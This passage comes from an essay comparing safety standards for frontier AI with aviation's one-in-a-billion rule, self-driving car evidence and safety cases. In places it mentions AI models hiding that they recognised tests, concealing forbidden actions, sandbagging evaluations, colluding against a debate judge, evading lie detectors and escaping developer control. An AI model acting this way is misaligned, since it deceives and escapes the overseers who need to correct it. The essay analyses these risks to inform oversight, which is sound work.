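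Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had told 80,000 Hours earlier in 2025 that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarized the alternative as detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and using other methods to fill the gaps. Such detection would still miss about a fifth of the model's use of concepts.

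*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work and now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who rely on reading it may miss more. Another is that AI systems have already misbehaved seriously, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

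*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces an Anthropic tool that translates a model's activations directly into ordinary language. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had apparently recognized that it was being tested but had not said so.

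The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can invent the thoughts people are trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

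The two companies may have changed direction too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks are tangled. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

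Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing what billions of connections do together. Gross and colleagues understood their tiny networks quite well, but with very short proofs, the highest minimum accuracy they could prove was nearly 30 percentage points below the networks' real accuracy. Cammarata's results are a good reason to keep some researchers working on full explanations, but they don't bring a guarantee much closer.

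### A model that hides its aims

Some researchers think that in turning to partial tools, the field is giving up the only defence that would work against a deceptive AI. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that much of the field no longer even aims to solve misalignment, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up".

The argument for a complete explanation is strongest for a model that understands how people are monitoring it. Behavioural tests can't support the strongest claims about such a model, and partial tools have a similar weakness. Researchers can check a lie detector, for example, only against lies they already know about. Nanda and colleagues admit that a detector might do very well on a benchmark by recognizing explicit thoughts about lying, but fail on real strategic deception. If developers train the model until the detector stops reacting,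 they may teach it to deceive in ways the detector can't recognize but a complete explanation would reveal.

Nobody has a complete account of a frontier model, however, so researchers who stop pursuing one don't remove an existing protection. Nanda and colleagues accept that in a technical sense they are giving up on full reverse-engineering, but they don't think it is necessary for their real goal of making the arrival of AGI go well. They want it to be one bet among many. Another commenter added that the vast majority of progress comes from gradual improvements.

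A partial tool also doesn't have to catch every act of deception. If a monitor has an independent one-in-ten chance of detecting each act, a model that deceives people on 50 occasions has about a 99.5 per cent chance of being caught at least once. But if the model uses a kind of deception that the monitor can't recognize, the monitor may miss all 50.

### Layers that fail together

The same question determines how much safety people gain by combining several partial measures. Pluralists' main argument for layering safeguards is that no single one is reliable enough when the harm could be catastrophic. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that nuclear plants already work this way, combining reliable equipment with monitoring and emergency plans. They include mathematical proof among the safeguards that need backup.

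At first, the arithmetic seems to strongly favour combining weak safeguards. A safeguard with a 1 per cent failure rate fails a tenth as often as one with a 10 per cent failure rate. But if ten of the weaker safeguards fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. Pluralists can therefore reject the argument from the logistic success curve that small improvements hardly matter, because several mediocre safeguards can together be excellent.

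The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai point out that if ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and always in the same cases, all ten together still fail 10 per cent of the time.

Real safeguards are likely to have partly correlated failures. Suppose there are three layers, and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.1 per cent. Now suppose each layer still misses 10 per cent, but a shared weakness lets 5 per cent of attacks past all three, and their other failures are independent. Together they then miss just over 5 per cent, about 50 times as many.

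A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, since 5 per cent of attacks would still get through. A layer without that weakness would cut this to about 2.5 per cent, even if it missed half of all attacks. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that fails for the same reasons as the rest.

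In principle, testing can reveal a shared flaw. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 50 would get through the layers with the shared flaw, compared with about one if the layers were independent. But the tests must include cases that trigger the flaw. If the flaw is that a very capable model can deceive every layer, tests on today's models may never trigger it.

Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques for aligning AI with human aims against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI rates the answers according to written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

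These three techniques share five possible causes of failure, so a company that used all three would have less protection than if they failed independently. One cause is progress in AI abilities. Human ratings could fail if models advance far beyond what people can judge, and the other two techniques could fail if abilities improve in sudden jumps. All three may also fail if a model becomes deceptive early in training, or if checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Finally, they may fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations, or if later training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

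Interpretability does better in this comparison, though not on deception, its critics' main worry. Dung and Mai consider representation engineering, which changes activations associated with particular concepts, as in the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think it avoids most of the shared weaknesses. But developers apply it after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that became deceptive early might already be able to fool it. It could then fail together with the three training techniques.

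Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, is one of the few techniques that Dung and Mai expect to withstand early deception. Its weaknesses, such as the chance that the two systems collude against the judge, mostly differ from those of representation engineering, so the two techniques might combine well. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

These are theoretical judgements, as Dung and Mai stress, and some look generous. For example, they expect representation engineering to work at any level of ability, while Nanda and colleagues report little progress on the messier parts of networks. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety tests and government controls, which could add layers that fail for other reasons. A shared weakness makes it more likely, but not certain, that several techniques will fail together.

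If shared weaknesses are the main threat to layered defence, pluralists have a good reason to keep funding ambitious interpretability. Suppose researchers have only a one-in-five chance of ever getting an ambitious interpretability method to work, but a working one would catch 90 per cent of attacks regardless of the weakness the other three layers share. On average, this would lower the share of attacks that get through from about 5 per cent to about 4.1 per cent. A fourth layer with the shared weakness would lower it by about a hundredth of a percentage point, even if it were certain to work.

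## Airliners and the one-in-a-billion failure standard

Aircraft designers have combined imperfect safeguards for decades, under a rule that sounds almost like a demand for certainty. A failure that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes this as a failure that nobody should expect even once in the working lives of all aircraft of that type, which means a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

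The rules allow less severe failures to happen more often. The limit is about one per ten million flight hours for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few passengers, and one per 100,000 hours for a "major" one, which makes the crew's job significantly harder.

### Where the figure came from

British regulators developed the one-in-a-billion figure while certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. All such faults together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷ total, which is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per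 flight hour. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and still uses it.

The limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of suffering a particular failure over 30 years. If the aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of crashes over that period would be about ten.

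Designers usually meet the limit with backups. Suppose an aircraft will crash if it loses all hydraulic power, and a hydraulic system fails once in 100,000 hours. If two such systems fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is ten times better than the limit. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire, both will fail about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times worse than the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, including burst tyres, bird strikes and maintenance errors.

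### Why testing cannot confirm it

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one in a billion, T is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts all commercial jet flying since 1959 at 1.97 billion hours. Even if all those jets had carried the same system and it had never failed, the record would be about a billion hours too short. The same formula gives the mileage a self-driving car would need in road tests.

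Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the usual shortcuts don't solve the problem for software. They first considered predicting a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as programmers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

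The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. As with other layered safeguards, the gain depends on the versions failing independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two versions fail together only once in ten million hours, testers will most likely miss it even after a century of testing, and they may conclude that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

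Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. They argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand flawless hours therefore justify very little confidence about the next billion. A developer's good record doesn't add much either. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, then by the same reasoning, the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten straight successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next attempt will fail.

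Computers have since made it practical to simulate far more hours of operation. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that confidence then depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

### What regulators do instead

Regulators do not apply the one-in-a-billion figure to software. The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178, sets no target for the rate of software errors because its drafters found no way to estimate it that they could trust. Instead, it prescribes how developers should work, requiring more reviews, tests and records when an error would have more serious consequences.

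Littlewood and Strigini summarized the policy as requiring a very low probability of failure and then, since nobody can prove that the requirement is met, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". In 2011 they acknowledged that some people had called this summary a caricature, but they still complained that the industry collected little evidence on how well the prescribed practices worked.

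For the aircraft as a whole, the FAA relies more on a design rule than on the one-in-a-billion figure. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and ensure that the aircraft would survive. A favourable calculation is not enough if experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen.

By contrast, guidelines from Britain's nuclear regulator in the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however carefully its developers had worked. A plant that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety system. A claim of one in 10,000 can be tested, since about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support it with 95 per cent confidence.

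Regulators also keep learning after an aircraft enters service. Flight recorders show investigators what went wrong, and regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of the same type. Certification therefore lets an aircraft fly while people continue to watch it, and the early flights provide evidence that no earlier test could have produced.

### Whether the number made flying safer

Flying has become much safer than it was when the British regulators made their estimate. At one severe accident per million hours, jets would have had about 78 in the 78.3 million hours they flew in 2025. Boeing counts five major accidents for that year, excluding the Air India crash in June because investigators had not yet established its cause.

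Airliner safety has improved for decades. For every million departures, early jets that airlines no longer fly, such as the Comet and the Boeing 707, had about three fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft. The recent Airbus A320neo family has had 0.04. Across all jets, the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* quotes the head of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), an airline trade body, as saying that there was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. In 2025, however, IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, two more than the five-year average.

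The one-in-a-billion standard doesn't explain all of this improvement. Boeing's figures show dramatic improvement in the first decade of jet travel, well before the FAA adopted the standard. The standard also covers only failures of the aircraft's systems, and a joint study by the FAA and the industry found in 2002 that human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents.

But the airliner accident rate has fallen since 1993, when Butler and Finelli warned that without a major change in how people designed and checked life-critical systems, disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". It fell even as airliners came to depend much more on software. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the ten-year fatal accident rate of the newest generation of jets, which pilots fly through computers, at 0.04 per million flights, about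 a third of the previous generation's. Newer jets have other advantages too, so this doesn't show that the software rules caused the improvement, but it does show that a system can be very safe even when nobody could have proved it beforehand.

The number probably helped most as a design target. No single part is reliable enough to meet it, so engineers had to add backups and look for anything that might disable them all. The target also helped them compare designs. Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think it is a mistake to demand such numbers for design errors, because doing so wastes effort and tempts people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a calculation that shows how little anyone knows is useful, because people can then decide openly whether to accept the risk.

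If regulators had insisted on statistical proof that designers had met the one-in-a-billion target before the first passenger flight, no airliner that depends on complex software could have entered service. The target was workable because regulators accepted weaker evidence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to bring the nose down by adjusting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A false reading from one sensor could trigger it, and if the reading persisted, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected its adjustment.

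Boeing classed the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing chose this rating because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the problem, correct it without exceptional skill, and if necessary follow a memorized procedure for switching off the stabilizer's motor.

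Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it only moved the stabilizer as MCAS would and did not simulate the broken sensor. In a real aircraft, a false sensor reading would also make the control column shake and set off warnings about conflicting speed and altitude readings. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced a much simpler emergency.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia faced this failure in flight. They eventually switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely, and the captain reported several of the warnings to an engineer. On the aircraft's next flight, the sensor was still wrong by about 20 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The new crew eventually failed to counter it fully, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

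Nine days later the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the fault and told pilots to use the existing procedure. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same kind of failure. They did switch off the motor, but the nose remained heavy. The flight data suggest that the motor was back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS acted again. All 157 people on board died. Learning from accidents therefore also failed, because the authorities had four months' warning but still relied on pilots to react as Boeing had assumed.

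None of the three crews had done so. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It stressed that it was not judging the pilots' actions, which was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also examined commercial causes, including production pressure and Boeing's aim of minimizing pilot training for the new model.

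### The standard and its application

The one-in-a-billion limit did not apply to MCAS, because Boeing had not classed its failure as catastrophic. That classification depended on a judgement about how pilots would respond, which strongly affects the crash rate. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. If one crew in ten fails to recover, there is one crash per million hours, a thousand times the limit. To meet the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail, and a few simulator sessions could not establish that.

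A higher hazard classification would have changed the design even without a probability calculation. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance then in force, said that designers should assume any single part might fail, and that such a failure should not prevent a safe landing. A function that one bad sensor could trigger would not have met this guidance if Boeing had accepted that pilots might lose control.

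Boeing was at fault for testing an unrealistically easy version of the emergency, but the standard also had a weakness. The FAA's guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, and it didn't clearly tell manufacturers to consider the effect of multiple alerts. The 2002 study had already warned that nobody had a satisfactory way to estimate human error in these assessments.

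Strict limits may also encourage manufacturers to classify hazards too leniently, since a catastrophic failure must be 10,000 times rarer than a major one. The NTSB did not say that this had influenced Boeing. Still, a regulator who sets a very strict limit for the worst category needs to check carefully which hazards manufacturers leave out of it.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) has since standardized how manufacturers assess systems, including flight controls. Under the new guidance, manufacturers should account for pilots' response times and rely on pilots only as far as experience and suitable tests justify. The FAA left the one-in-a-billion figure unchanged.

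### What frontier AI lacks

The one-in-a-billion standard was workable in aviation, even though nobody could prove that an aircraft met it, partly because aircraft designs change slowly. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing as little as possible from one design to the next, because a good record is evidence about a new product only if it closely resembles the old ones. Even the 737 MAX was mostly a familiar aircraft, but its fatal weakness was in a new function. AI companies release new frontier models every few months, often with abilities that nobody specifically designed, so one model's safe record is weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

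Frontier AI does get enough use to provide plenty of evidence. If a chatbot answers 100 million requests a day, it takes only a month to collect the 3 billion failure-free cases needed to support a failure rate of one in a billion per request. But somebody would have to recognize every failure, and a subtly harmful answer is much harder to spot than a plane crash. The result would also apply only to that model and to similar requests. And a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to escape control could pass the test.

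AI mostly lacks public incident data. Aviation investigators publish their findings even when they embarrass a manufacturer, while AI companies can usually keep what they learn from their own failures private, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat.

Learning from accidents also requires that people survive them and can stop the next one. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, regulators grounded the whole fleet. They could not take an AI system out of service in the same way if it had copied itself beyond its developer's control.

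## Self-driving cars and the cost of waiting for near-perfection

Airlines can keep flying their existing aircraft, which are already very safe, while regulators examine a new one. But human drivers kill tens of thousands of people in the United States every year, so a rule that keeps safer self-driving cars off the road allows deaths they would have prevented. RAND, an American research organization, has estimated the number of these deaths, and driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to test some of its assumptions.

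### How far a test fleet would have to drive

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the zero-failure formula from the previous section to calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which then had 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

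The 12.5-year estimate applies only if nobody dies. If there are deaths, and the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test that could reliably detect the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. If the cars are only 5 per cent safer, it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

A modest safety standard is therefore harder to verify than a strict one. By the same formula, cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers would need to drive about 51 billion miles to show that they were safer at all. Cars 90 per cent safer would have about a 74 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, which would be enough to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

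Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so developers can learn about them much sooner. The same fleet could drive the necessary 3.9 million injury-free miles in two months. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not provide enough evidence about deaths before release. They recommended simulations, pilot programmes, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

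### Lives lost by waiting

A year later, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves studied how much harm waiting would do. *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compares allowing driverless cars on sale when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

The calculation uses a simple model, which Kalra and Groves (2017) describe in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. It estimates deaths each year with and without driverless cars. It relies on the user's assumptions, rather than predictions, about how quickly the cars spread, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The user also chooses how much human-driven cars improve and whether people travel more.

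Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. The 10 per cent policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them over 15 years, and in every one over 30 years. According to their report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the short-term gain could reach hundreds of thousands of lives, and the long-term gain could in many cases exceed half a million.

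RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of traffic after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near-perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040, reach the same share of traffic in 30 years, and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

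HealthDay's *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017) quotes Russ Martin, of an association of state road-safety officials, calling the analysis "deeply speculative", partly because nobody agreed on how to compare the cars with human drivers. Kalra's spouse was also president of a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the report.

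### Changing the assumptions

A simplified version of RAND's example shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that, without driverless cars, 40,000 people a year would die on the roads. The cars' share of traffic rises steadily to 80 per cent and then stays there. The rise takes 40 years if they go on sale in 2020 and 30 if they go on sale later. Any improvement in their safety is steady and stops at 90 per cent.

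| When the cars go on sale, and how safe they are | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020, 10 per cent safer, improving to 90 per cent by 2035 | 840,000 |
| 2040, 90 per cent safer | 430,000 |
| 2020, 10 per cent safer, improving to 90 per cent by 2040 | 820,000 |
| 2020, 10 per cent safer, never improving | 96,000 |
| 2025, 90 per cent safer | 860,000 |

The first two rows follow RAND's example. The totals are lower than RAND's because they leave out growth in traffic, but early release still saves about twice as many lives.

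Kalra and Groves assume that the cars improve faster once they are in wide use, because they meet more unusual situations. Without this advantage, the result barely changes. If the early cars take until 2040 to become 90 per cent safer, as they would without early release, they still save 820,000 lives. Early release saves more lives in this example mainly because the cars start to spread 20 years sooner.

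Learning on the road matters more for how long the strict policy must wait. Groves told HealthDay that near-perfect cars may be extremely hard to achieve without widespread use, which would justify assuming a long delay. But if developers could achieve them with five more years of testing, waiting would save slightly more lives than early release. Waiting would also be much better if the early cars never improved, for example because manufacturers lost interest in safety once they were allowed to sell them.

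### The Cruise accident

These figures leave out the chance that an early accident turns people against the technology. Groves warned that the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years" if the public was not ready for deaths (Said, 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). In RAND's example, a 20-year halt starting in 2023 would end three years after the release date under the strict policy, so early release would have gained almost nothing.

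A permanent halt would be worse. Assuming near-perfect cars carried no risk of a permanent halt, early release would save more lives on average only if its own risk of one was below about 47 per cent. Kalra thought the best standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented safety information, and Cruise stopped all its driverless operations. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger write in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that this accident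 and a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

But the rest of the industry did not stop. Cars from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, drove more than 39 million miles without a human driver in 2024, roughly four times as many as in 2023. The accident seems to have set back one company much more than the technology, although a death caused by the market leader might have had a wider effect.

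A stricter limit on crash rates might not have saved Cruise, because the company also lost regulators' trust through its handling of the accident. Outsiders also could not easily judge whether its cars were safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the one company that published enough information about its mileage.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those that police recorded among human drivers in the same areas, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Its cars were in about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the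 human rate.

The company did this analysis itself, though its methods have passed peer review and it publishes the data. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record in a different way. Driverless car companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each one.

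Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers (1.28 compared with 4.06) over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* had estimated about half that reduction for cars that only saw better than people and never became incapacitated.

Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains why they injured fewer people. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than that average and still drive worse than a careful person.

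Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. This is consistent with learning on the road, but the rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, and the mix of cities changed. The cars were also much more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers before they were in wide use. An earlier study that Teoh and colleagues cite put the crash rate of Google's test cars 64 per cent below the human rate in 2017.

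Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* uses Waymo's record to argue that it is reasonable to expect driverless cars to be ten times safer than human drivers. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the standard is unachievable, but Waymo produced most of the evidence by carrying passengers without a driver. If regulators had demanded the same evidence before release, Waymo could not have collected it. The company expanded city by city, relying on internal tests and a safety case, which was close to the pilot programmes that Kalra and Paddock had recommended.

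Nobody yet knows how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers, and Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles to tell. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Equally dangerous cars would have about a one-in-five chance of having one death or none over that distance. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

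Waymo's total is very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their test requires that nobody die in those miles. It also uses a death rate for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

The number of deaths linked to self-driving cars depends on which crashes are counted. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count of every death in a crash involving a Waymo would include his, even if the Waymo was not at fault.

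Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the company's simulations are.

### Which AI systems resemble cars

The case for releasing driverless cars before they are nearly perfect depends on three facts about driving: human drivers already kill people, a crash usually harms only those nearby, and engineers can learn from each crash.

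Even for cars, the last two are only partly true. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A software fault can affect a whole fleet, while a careless human driver endangers only the surroundings of one car. RAND's model also left out the possibility of terrorists hacking the cars, as Said noted.

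Mistakes also don't always lead to successful repairs. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. A year later, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents had happened after the change.

Some uses of frontier AI are much like driving. A system that helps doctors read scans works alongside people who already miss tumours. A mistake usually harms one patient, and later tests often reveal it. A hospital that waits for a near-perfect system may miss tumours that one merely better than current practice would have found. Medical advice from a chatbot is less clear-cut. It may help people who cannot see a doctor, but the company may never learn which answers did harm, and the same error could reach millions of users.

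The argument for releasing self-driving cars before they are nearly perfect fails for AI that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Releasing such a system would not replace an existing source of deaths, as replacing human drivers would, and it could lead to a worldwide epidemic before anyone learned enough to prevent it. An AI that could escape its developers' control raises the same problem. An AI that trains other AI systems also differs from a car because its mistakes could carry over into every later model.

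Supporters of rapid development can reply that powerful AI might cure diseases, so delaying it would also lead to deaths. This is a serious argument, but a fair comparison also includes the lives that releasing the AI would put at risk. Suppose a five-year delay caused 100,000 deaths a year, or 500,000 in total. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than one in 16,000. But it might not lower that chance at all if a less careful developer went ahead in the meantime.

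A frontier model can also belong to several of these categories at once. A robotaxi only drives, so regulators can judge it mainly by its crashes. A model that reads scans well may also be able to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The lives it would save in hospitals are a good reason to let hospitals use it, but a much weaker reason to give everyone access to all its abilities.

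## Safety cases, from the Nimrod crash to frontier AI

Regulators can judge a robotaxi by its crashes, but nobody can wait for a frontier model to cause a catastrophe. Its developer has to argue from other evidence that it is safe enough. Engineers have a standard form for such arguments, the safety case, which Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. AI companies have begun to use it too.

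### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. In its example, a company wants to let anyone with a free account use its new model. The objective is the claim that, in any year, the model has less than a one in ten million chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

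The company supports this claim with an "inability argument" that the model is not capable of causing such a disaster. Experts list the abilities it would need, which might include guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and the company argues that the model has none of them. Its evidence includes the experts' report, its own test results, a report by outside red teams, and a forecast of how much more the model might do once users find better ways to prompt it. The scope allows for a year of such improvements and some further training. If the model goes beyond either margin, the argument no longer applies and the company must write a new case.

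Critics then look for rebuttals, which safety engineers call "defeaters". One might object that the testers were bad at prompting, and another that the model recognized the tests and did badly on purpose. The company can respond with new evidence or change the model. Otherwise it has to record the doubt and decide whether to accept it.

Most steps in a safety case are judgements, so a computer can't check them as it can the steps of a formal proof. The model in the example could have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, even if every test result were correct. The figure of one in ten million also depends almost entirely on the argument, because confirming it from experience alone would take about 30 million years of use without a disaster, by the zero-failure formula for aircraft.

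### Who decides what is safe enough

Usually the developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. Nuclear and railway operators need a regulator to approve their safety case before they can get a licence. The burden of proof is on them, because the system counts as unsafe until they convince the regulator otherwise. A frontier AI company that uses safety cases voluntarily may fill all three roles itself.

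Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to fixed rules when nobody yet knows which precautions work, since a rule could lock in a poor one. They acknowledge that reviewers have to use their judgement, so a weak case may get through. They also note that the documents may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a regulator is doing its job.

There is also little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners think they do. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues, including Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argue that a safety case can give people false assurance because a good one is very difficult to write or review. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

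### The Nimrod's safety case

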